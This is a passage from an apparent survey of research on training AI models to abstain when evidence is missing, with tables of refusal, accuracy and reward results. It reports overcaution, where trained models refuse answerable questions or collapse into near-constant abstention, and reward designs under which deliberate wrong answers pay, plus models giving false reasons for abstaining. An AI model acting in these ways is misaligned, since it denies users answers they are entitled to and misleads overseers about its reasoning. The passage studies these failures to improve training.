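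The high refusal rates also don't show that the models judged the evidence well. About a third of the test questions are subjective or philosophical, so the problem with them isn't a missing detail in the picture. To check for false refusals, the researchers asked each model to describe 176 images, and none refused. This is an easy test because nearly any image supports some description. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, hardly changed, which suggests that the models hadn't begun refusing everything.

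Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing the Line*, came closer to labelling pairs by correctness. They asked LLaVA-1.5 each question several times and used the share of correct answers, $c$, as its confidence. Where $c$ was high, they preferred the correct answer to a refusal. Where it was low, they preferred a refusal to a wrong answer. For questions in between they used two pairs, one preferring the correct answer to a wrong one and the other preferring a refusal to a wrong one, with the loss

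$$-c\,\log\sigma(\beta h_1)-(1-c)\,\log\sigma(\beta h_2)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ measure how far training has shifted the log-odds in favour of the preferred reply in each pair.

This resembles the weighting derived above, but it doesn't set a threshold in the same way because neither pair compares the correct answer with the refusal. The loss keeps falling as both $h_1$ and $h_2$ grow, for any $c$. The confidence controls how strongly each pair influences training, so the balance between answering and refusing depends partly on when training stops.

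The method worked reasonably well. The table averages the 7-billion-parameter model's published results on four benchmarks of answerable questions, in points per 100 questions. The last column covers only the VizWiz questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable. Blind people asked these questions about their own photographs.

| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 3 | Refused, VizWiz |
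|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0% | 41% | 18 | −64 | 9% |
| Supervised | 42% | 42% | 16% | 26 | −6 | 76% |
| Confidence-weighted DPO | 53% | 26% | 21% | 32 | −10 | 70% |

VizWiz is a reasonable proxy for blurred receipts, since a blind photographer can't check whether the picture is sharp. Supervised training and DPO both greatly increased refusals on VizWiz. Wang and colleagues score the results with a penalty of 1 point per error, which favours DPO. If the penalty is above about 2.1 points, the more cautious supervised model does better.

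### When the documents don't contain the answer

The same question arises for systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sorted questions by whether the model could answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. If either source was enough, they ranked the true answer above "I don't know". If neither was, they applied the stricter standard from the café example and ranked "I don't know" above both wrong answers and the true one, because they reasoned that rewarding a correct answer without support would encourage speculation.

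The training added two terms to DPO: supervised learning on the preferred reply, and a classifier that predicts which of the four groups a question belongs to. The starting model, a version of Llama-2-7B trained to cope with irrelevant passages, never abstained, and gave 46 right answers and 54 wrong ones per 100 questions. After the new training, it gave 42 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and abstained on 36. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, the total rises from about −115 to −24, a large gain but still below the 0 for always abstaining.

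Removing parts of the method shows what each one contributed. The last column below is worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Abstains when neither source has the answer | Abstains when at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65% | 21% |
| Without the DPO term | 79% | 54% |
| Without the supervised term | 4% | under 1% |
| Without wrong answers as rejected replies | 39% | 5% |
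| Without unanswerable questions | 0% | 0% |

The model learned to abstain through supervised learning and learned when to answer through DPO. Without the supervised term, it hardly ever abstained, although the derivation puts the threshold near one third even for a model that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of answering. That threshold applies to fully trained models, so it can poorly predict the result of a short DPO run that starts with almost no abstentions. Sun and colleagues observed that DPO mainly made the rejected replies less likely and did little to make the preferred ones more likely.

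They also varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. Abstention improved as the share rose to about 70%, but above that the model declined to answer too often. As the share grew, the model also made less use of passages that contained the answer. The derivation predicts this effect of the training mix.

### The price in false abstentions

The full version of Divide-Then-Align abstained on about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. Models trained with TIDE also abstained when given the right images, at rates that varied widely between runs. In the first of two runs on InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate was 13.5% and the model abstained on 6.2% of the right images. In the second, the mirage rate was 2.9%, the lowest of all 15 runs, but the model abstained on 44.3% of the right images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

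Much of this variation is in the threshold for abstaining, which a developer can adjust after training. When Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the word that begins a refusal in one Qwen2.5-VL-7B run, false abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from about 6% to 10.3%. Two runs had ended at different points on nearly the same selective-classification curve. Their mirage rates had differed by 8.1 percentage points, but differed by at most 2.7 at equal rates of false abstention.

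The best point on that curve depends on how often images are missing or wrong. In the TIDE test, three quarters of the images were missing or wrong. If only one in 100 were, the average Qwen2.5-VL-7B run would add about 120 false abstentions per 1,000 questions and prevent about four mirages.

How much harm the false abstentions do depends on which answers they replaced. When trained on right images only, the model answered 56% of questions about them correctly and 44% wrongly. When trained on all four kinds of image, it answered 52% correctly and about 26% wrongly, and abstained on 22%. So of every 22 false abstentions, roughly 4 replaced a right answer and 18 a wrong one. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, training on all four kinds gives a higher score once the penalty for an error exceeds about a quarter of a point.

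A separate detector can prevent about as many mirages as TIDE. SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, can be used to discard answers when the match is poor. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gave the same mirage rate as TIDE, 6.0%, with slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8% compared with 29.2%). But TIDE correctly answered 45% of questions paired with the right image, compared with 38% for the screened model, since a filter can't improve the model's answers. TIDE's advantage was clearer on other models. At equal false abstention rates, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in 9 of 13 configurations, and the detector had the lower rate in one.

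The most serious drawback appears in a test of retrieval systems. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features that its wiki first described after March 2025. The models could search only the older pages, so to abstain correctly on these 300, they had to admit that they lacked the information. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B made a confident guess of a kind that can sound careful. It replied that the item isn't recognised in the game and therefore gives none, but the armor exists and gives 4 points.

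Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average rate of correct abstention was 17% without search results and 56% with five passages. When models could request more passages, the rate fell to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. A few related passages seem to help a model detect missing information, but more passages seem to make it easier to find something that looks like an answer.

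Thakur and colleagues also tested Trust-Align, a method that trains models to decline when the retrieved passages don't support an answer. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search missed the relevant passage for 9% of answerable questions, so some of those abstentions were justified, but this explains only a small part of the drop in attempts. They found that this model and two others trained to abstain had moved along the trade-off between abstaining and answering that general-purpose models already showed, without improving on it. Gemma 4 31B, which is about ten times larger and has no such training, abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

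## Do models trained to abstain recognise missing evidence or react to cues?

A model can do well on a test of abstention without checking its evidence. If the unanswerable examples in its training were black images, it may have learned to look for the total on a receipt, or only to answer "I cannot read it" when the image is black. Testing it on more black images can't show which it learned, because it would abstain in both cases.

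Two other photographs could. One is a sharp photograph of a receipt with the total torn off, and the other is a dim photograph in which the total is still legible. A model that looks for the total would abstain on the torn receipt and read the dim one. A model that reacts to darkness would do the opposite. Researchers use several tests built on this idea:

| Test | What changes | A model that checks the evidence | A model that follows a cue |
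|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable control | The missing evidence returns and the rest stays the same | Answers | Still abstains |
| New wording or a new kind of gap | The evidence is still missing, but the input looks different | Still abstains | Often answers |
| Reordered options | "Cannot be determined" moves to another place in the list | Makes the same choice | May choose differently |
| Gradual degradation | The damage increases in steps | Abstains more as the evidence disappears | Abstains at an unrelated point, or never |

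### Putting the evidence back

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. The method is self-distillation, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier, but instead of a solution, the teacher receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't.

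After ten training updates, Qwen3-4B's rate of correct abstention on 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science rose from 47% to 86%. Li and Gu then repeated the training with the missing sentence restored to the payphone question, which made it answerable. This time the rate was 46%, close to the original 47%.

The second result shows that ten updates on a payphone question don't always raise abstention, but not that the trained model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the question has an answer, the teacher and student both answer it, so the student has little to learn. The answerable test questions provide better evidence, because false abstention on them rose only from 0% to 3%. A model that had learned to abstain regardless of the question would have declined many more of them.

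Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, paired each training question with three sets of documents: those containing the answer, the same documents plus misleading ones, and the misleading ones alone. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer in the first two cases and to write "Insufficient information" in the third, so it could not decide when to abstain just by detecting misleading documents. On new questions, the model abstained whenever the search had missed the answer, and almost never when the answer was there. When the documents contained the answer, it answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as a version trained only on the first two cases, which never abstained.

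The choice of unanswerable examples mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced the misleading documents with documents from other questions, the trained model answered 67% of the unsupported questions overall and 99% of those on TriviaQA, where it is most likely to remember the answer. It apparently learned to abstain when the documents were obviously irrelevant, which is easier than noticing that relevant-looking ones lack the answer.

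### New kinds of missing evidence

Even the successful version had learned something narrower than "abstain when the evidence is insufficient". Li and colleagues tested it, without further training, on other kinds of gap:

| What the model received | Unsupported questions it answered |
|---|---|
| Search misses like those in training | 0% |
| Misses from a different search method | 0.1% |
| One necessary document, with the others missing | 83% |
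| Constructed examples of insufficient evidence, unseen wording | 77% |
| Constructed examples, familiar wording | 98% |
| Constructed examples using negation | 99% |

The model did no better with familiar wording than with new wording, so unfamiliar phrases can't be the whole explanation. The kind of evidence missing seems to matter more. In training, every document in the unanswerable cases was a distractor, so one genuine document may have been enough to make the model treat the question as answerable. A model trained on blacked-out receipts could make the same mistake when blur hides only the last two digits of a total.

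*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites similarly uneven results from experiments that removed information from the evidence given to fact-checking models. Whether the models detected the omission depended on what was missing.

Some abilities carry over to new tests. TIDE, the method trained on blank and mismatched images, also reduced mirages on a separate benchmark. Li and Gu tried five short training questions with no numbers or mathematical terms, each describing a situation with too little information to decide. Correct abstention on their usual test still averaged 77%. The models learned from missing information in one subject and recognised missing information in others, although the test questions were all text.

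### When "unknown" is on the list

Many tests offer abstention as an option, which may itself be a cue. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions with "Unknown" added as an option, though every answer was either true or false. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The extra option had little effect on four-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

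When Ling and colleagues replaced the "Unknown" option with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often. When the extra option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues conclude that much of the abstention imitates a surface pattern and doesn't express real uncertainty.

Their results also allow a milder reading. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions is right half the time. If it knew the answers to a share $k$ of the abandoned questions and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

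$$k+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)=0.66$$

so $k$ would be about 0.32. On average, then, the models were quite unsure, and abstaining at 66% would be the right choice if an error cost more than about 2 points. The random word fits this reading too, because one model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof, and the models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer.

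Offering the option therefore seems to make models abstain more readily without removing their ability to tell which questions are hard. However, it makes their explanations unreliable. When asked why they had abstained, the models cited a problem with the question at least 94.6% of the time, even though every question had an answer.

### Abstention-option capture

Training can turn this willingness into a habit. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) examines small models trained on larger models' answers. This training tends to reduce refusals, and an obvious fix is to add refusals to the training data. Rath took them from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that asks which of two people a description fits. Half of the questions don't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown".

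Rath then tested the trained models on ARC-Easy science questions, all of which have a correct answer among the choices. The models took the test once with the usual four options and once with "Cannot be determined" added. The percentages in the first column are shares of the training data.

| Training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Took the option |
|---|---|---|---|
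| None | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Ordinary examples only | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% refusals | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% refusals | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% matched pairs, half refusals | 75% | 55% | 36% |

The models had learned to choose the abstention option whenever it was offered, which Rath calls abstention-option capture, but they had not lost any scientific knowledge. Scores that exclude answerable questions do not detect this problem, and several fairness measures improved.

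Each matched pair contains an ambiguous question and a version with the missing information restored. Rath also used these pairs for DPO, preferring "unknown" for the ambiguous question and the correct person for the restored version. The next table compares this training mix with others. The first two columns cover BBQ, and the last two give the share of answerable questions in two other tests on which the model chose the added option.

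| Training | Abstains, unanswerable | Abstains, answerable | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary examples only | 15% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| DPO on matched pairs | 100% | 66% | 87% | 68% |
| 0.1% matched pairs | 30% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5% matched pairs | 21% | 7% | 39% | 33% |
| 5% matched pairs in mixed formats | 28% | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5% of the model's own earlier answers | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
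| Penalty for departing from the original model | 3% | under 1% | 5% | 7% |

The DPO model's accuracy fell by 49 points on ARC-Challenge and 33 on MMLU when the option was added. Models trained with small amounts of matched pairs avoided a total collapse on BBQ but still met Rath's definition of capture, which is choosing the option at least 5 points more often than the original model on two or more tests.

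The last three mixes avoided capture, but two of them left abstention on the unanswerable questions below the level that ordinary training produced. The third, the mixed-format version, presented the pairs as lettered choices, free text or shuffled options, so that no single format was associated with abstaining. The model trained on it abstained on 28% of the unanswerable questions and did not choose the abstain option elsewhere. However, its accuracy on answerable BBQ questions was 52%, compared with 57% after ordinary training.

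The answerable controls may have failed here because the model was too small, so the result doesn't show that they can't work in DPO. The original SmolLM2-1.7B got only 55% of the answerable BBQ questions right, where choosing between the two people at random would give 50%. If it could barely tell the restored versions from the ambiguous ones, the pairs gave it conflicting labels for inputs that looked alike. Li and colleagues' models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and a more visible difference to learn.

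Some models often choose the added option even before they are trained to abstain. SmolLM2-360M chose it on 93% of ARC-Challenge questions, so a high rate after training means little without the rate before it.

### Degrading images step by step

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (October 2026), Hao and Floresca gradually degraded medical images that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, had diagnosed correctly and confidently. They added noise or blur in 13 steps and finished with a black image. The model always had the option to abstain.

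For each dataset, they found the first step at which the share of confident correct answers was no higher than a model could get by always giving the same answer. The table shows how often MedGemma abstained at that step and on the black image.

| Dataset | Abstained at that point, noise | Abstained at that point, blur | Abstained on a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (photographs of the retina) | 35% | 84% | 100% |
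| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about scans) | 16% | 13% | 12% |

Only the retina results look like a model responding to the loss of evidence. On skin lesions, MedGemma gave the same diagnosis for all 346 black images. On scans, it abstained slightly less often on black images than on merely damaged ones.

The retina result depended on the order of the options. Abstention had been last in the list, under the letter F. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, abstention on black images fell from 100% to 0%. With the list reversed, the model mostly kept giving the letter it had most often given for badly damaged images. For black images that letter was F, which now meant that the patient had no diabetic eye disease.

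When the abstention option was moved to the middle of the list and given a different letter, MedGemma still chose it on 81% of badly blurred images and 34% of noisy ones. Abstention had been its most common choice on both before the move. The letter therefore doesn't fully explain the abstentions, and MedGemma may have had some ability to recognise that blurred images were unreadable, even though its perfect score on black images depended on the option's position.

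These results come from one model and at most 346 images per dataset. The other two models rarely gave confident correct answers to begin with. One of them, Ovis, abstained on every undamaged retina photograph and would have scored perfectly on a test that used only black images. The point at which Hao and Floresca measured abstention also depends on their method. Under another reasonable definition of that point, abstention on blurred retinas would be 28% instead of 84%.

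Ling and colleagues found that moving "Unknown" changed abstention by at most 4.1 points, so sensitivity to order is not universal. Testing for this sensitivity is easy, so a study has little excuse for not doing it.

### What the model detects and what it replies

A model might detect missing evidence internally and answer anyway. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tests for this with natural photographs, half of them paired with questions the image can't answer. When eight open models were given only the question, they abstained on 11% of the unanswerable ones. When the prompt asked whether the image contained enough information, they correctly said no for 78%. For three closed models, the figures were 16% and 95%. The direct prompt also made the models more likely to reject questions in general, and the open models rejected 23% of the answerable ones and the closed models 32%.

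The paper then found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, even when the prompt didn't mention answerability. The questions were chosen so that their wording would not reveal which were answerable. Older tests are less carefully controlled. In one of them, a classifier that never saw the image could pick out the unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy. In part of another, a classifier that never saw the question did so with over 99% accuracy, because the researchers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells.

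In Li and Gu's test, Qwen3-4B's reasoning noted missing information for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 43% of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. The model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, with scores of 0.957 and 0.955. The training seems to have taught the model to act on missing information it could already detect.

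This is the best evidence against the view that trained abstention is mere habit, but a signal that researchers can read from a model's activations may be specific to the questions they used to find it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to turn its internal signal into an explicit decision to answer or abstain before replying. On new questions from the same dataset, correct decisions rose from 57% to 86%, and the decision score separated answerable from unanswerable questions at 0.93. Separation was only 0.57 and 0.58 on two other datasets, so the signal wasn't a general detector of missing visual evidence.

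Hao and Floresca could also predict from MedGemma's activations whether it would abstain, with scores of 0.90 to 0.99. But that choice depended on the order of the options, so activations that predict it don't necessarily represent whether evidence is missing.

Whether a model abstains from habit or because it recognises missing evidence is better treated as a matter of degree. Rath's DPO model abstained on 100% of unanswerable questions but also on 66% of answerable ones, so it was mostly following a habit. Li and Gu's model abstained on 86% and 3% respectively, so it was responding to a real difference between the two. Li and colleagues' model was almost perfect on the kind of missing evidence it was trained on and poor on other kinds, which suggests that models learn to recognise each kind separately.

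### What an evaluation should report

A claim that training has taught a model to abstain when evidence is missing needs more than a higher abstention rate. For receipts, a convincing evaluation would report the following:

- How often the model handles both halves of a matched pair correctly, abstaining when the total is missing and answering when it is there. A model that abstains at the same rate $a$ on both, regardless of the evidence, succeeds on $a(1-a)$ of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.
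- The same figures for the original model and for a copy given ordinary training, over repeated runs. Rath found that merely rerunning one untrained model turned 27% of its refusals into stereotyped answers.
- Results for kinds of damage that training didn't include, such as a torn receipt or a partly hidden total, and for differently worded questions. Asking for a direct answer also belongs here, since that instruction doubled the mirage rate of Ahmed and colleagues' starting model.
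- Accuracy and abstention at each level of blur, because an average can hide a model that abstains on legible receipts and guesses on illegible ones.
- Results with and without an offered abstention option, and with the option in different places. If users will write free questions, the main result should come from free replies.
- How often the model answers correctly with the evidence removed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) doesn't count every such answer as a clean error, because models are often right from memory. Whether to count the answer as wrong depends on whether the user wanted a true total or a total read from this receipt.
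- Separate scores for noticing the gap, abstaining and giving the right reason. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) already scores the first two separately. The third can differ sharply from both: in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, one method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a valid account of what was missing.

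## Do rewards that score abstention produce calibrated refusal?

With abstention pairs, the threshold for answering depends on how developers label and mix the pairs. With reinforcement learning, they can set the threshold through the reward. The model writes its own replies, a grader marks each one as right, wrong or abstained, and each outcome earns a fixed number of points. Developers don't have to decide in advance which receipts are too blurred to read. A model that maximised its expected points would follow Chow's rule, but training doesn't always produce such a model.

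### Three outcomes and one threshold

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They train with GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one reply with a wrong total, a grader that counts both as failures gives them the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. If the grader distinguishes three outcomes instead, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely.

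Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that can come with retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

On a subset so hard that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time. In a test without the documents, it got 39% right and 16% wrong, and abstained on 45%. This test is the closest Wei and colleagues come to a degraded input. The result is encouraging because removing the documents reduced right answers and increased abstentions without increasing wrong answers.

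The three rewards also fix the threshold at one half, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average. If an abstention earns $a$ instead of zero, the threshold becomes

$$t=\frac{1+a}{2}$$

Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$. The last two columns show their results per 100 questions after applying penalties of 1 and 3 points per error.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
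|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

The reward changed the model's behavior as intended. The version trained for a threshold of 0.75 does best under the matching penalty of 3, though it barely beats always abstaining. But each row is a separately trained model, so, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, changing the penalty for errors generally means retraining or switching models.

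*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the incentive to abstain with the difficulty of the question. It estimates the chance of success from the $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers in a group as $\hat p=n_c/(n_c+n_w)$, then adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. Suppose eight replies to a blurred receipt include two correct totals, four wrong ones and two abstentions. Ordinary GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of about 0.30. Because $\hat p$ is one third, TIAR raises that to about 0.63. On an easy receipt, the adjustment is negative and discourages abstention.

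They adjust the advantage instead of the reward because, on a hard question, a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average and so lowers the advantage of the few correct answers. When they tried raising the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

TIAR strengthens the incentive on very easy and very hard questions but doesn't move the threshold for abstaining. If abstaining earns $1-2p$ and answering earns $2p-1$, the two rewards are still equal at $p = 1/2$. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, with average accuracy almost unchanged. Each result comes from a single training run, and scaling the adjustment by 0.3 made both abstention and accuracy collapse, so the method may be less stable than the averages suggest.

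### Collapse into constant abstention

A reward for abstaining can also teach a model to stop answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where training adjusts $v$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per error, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $m=p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. The expected score changes with $v$ at the rate

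$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,m$$

If most training questions are too hard, $m$ is negative on average and $v$ falls. It falls on the easy questions too, because the model uses many of the same mechanisms for every question. The easy questions should raise $v$ again, since $m$ is positive for them, but this effect is very weak once the model rarely answers. The factor multiplying $m$ drops from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand.

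The penalty developers usually add for drifting away from the starting model doesn't prevent this. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on $v$ contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 100% in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter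 model's probability of answering fell just as fast, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. When a group of $G$ replies contains one answer and $G-1$ abstentions, the answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In a group of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The threshold for answering therefore returns to one half, and a developer who wanted more caution gets confident guesses when the model's chance of being right is between one half and the intended threshold. TruthRL is unaffected because its penalty of 1 already sets the threshold at one half. Its training data may also have prevented the collapse, since Llama started with slightly more right answers than wrong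 ones when it had the documents.

The opposite extreme is a model that never abstains. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give $1-t$ points for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If every reply in a group is an answer, training has no abstentions to reinforce. Raising $t$ has no effect in that case, because it lowers all the rewards equally and training subtracts their average.

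The outcome can also depend on how fast the model's accuracy improves during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with numerical answers. With a threshold of about 0.75, the model kept answering, because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. With a threshold of 0.90, accuracy reached only 77–80%, and the model abstained even on problems it had always solved. The model doesn't seem to have decided separately for each problem in either run.

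Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw the same collapse in mathematics and changed what training maximises. If an abstention is worth $c$ and a right answer 1, they maximise

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right})+c\log\big(1-P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

The new objective's first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, so training always strongly favors attempting some problems. With $c=0.4$, Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstained on every training problem after ordinary training, but with the new objective it got 21% right and abstained on 58%.

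The logarithms also change the best policy. Suppose a model could set its rate of answering separately for each problem, with a fixed chance $p$ of being right when it answers. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it should always answer when $p\ge c$ and otherwise answer with probability

$$\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

Avoiding the collapse means accepting some guessing. At $c=0.8$, if the model reads a receipt correctly 40% of the time, it would answer one time in three, whereas Chow's rule would have it abstain every time.

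### Rewarding a stated confidence

A developer can also leave abstention out of training altogether. The model always gives an answer with a probability, and software hides the answer if the probability is below the user's threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated probability, the reward is

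$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

This reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model does best to report confidence $q=p$, which gives an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They degraded two thirds of the inputs, removing one of the necessary paragraphs from half of these and both from the other half. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, against 0.37 and 63.0% for a model trained only for correctness. The correctness-only model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (it had a separation score of 0.50, compared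 with 0.69 for RLCR). On six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still too large for a user to take its stated confidence literally.

The grader checked only whether the answer matched the reference answer, so a memorized answer earned the full point even when the question's paragraphs were missing. The guess of 4.50 about a black photograph also earned the full point.

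The reward must include a point for correct answers, because a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and honest confidence is easiest to report when the answer is clearly wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at three levels of difficulty. A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0 in every row, so the model earns more by making one wherever the expected reward is negative.

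| Reward | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.8$ | Deliberate errors pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.16 | Always |
| Logarithmic alone | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.50 | Always |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | −0.30 | −0.27 | 0.30 | Below about 0.65 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.48 | Below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | Never |

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. Each cell below shows accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. BigMath contains mathematics problems, and the HotpotQA questions had two of their sources removed at random.

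| Reward | BigMath | HotpotQA, sources removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95%, 75%, 32% | 63%, 43%, 21% |
| Brier alone, or logarithmic alone | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 94%, 70%, 27% | 20%, 6%, 2% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 95%, 75%, 32% | 53%, 23%, 10% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 95%, 75%, 31% | 63%, 42%, 20% |

The two pure scores eliminated almost all accuracy. The two intermediate rewards lowered accuracy most where the questions were hard or the evidence was missing, as the theory predicts. However, the reward that used twice the Brier score did not lower accuracy on BigMath.

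Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. That is arguably the best reply when the sources are missing. But under the logarithmic variant, accuracy on the easy questions fell from 63% to 20%, so the model was also withholding answers it could have given. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the evidence should state with full confidence that there isn't enough information or speculate with near-zero confidence.

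RLCR has its own weakness, which is that it barely rewards improvement on very hard questions. Because $p^2$ is almost flat near zero, raising the chance of success from 1% to 5% increases the expected reward by only 0.0024. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and they make a right answer worth 2 points in their experiments. On the same kind of question mixture that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. With a threshold applied afterwards, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence came from a small classifier reading the model's internal activations, so the result may not hold for a probability that the model writes out.

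### Can a model learn to follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the prompt instead and letting the model decide whether to answer. But the small open models Moon tested abstained far more when the prompt listed abstention as a possible reply, while the threshold itself had little effect.

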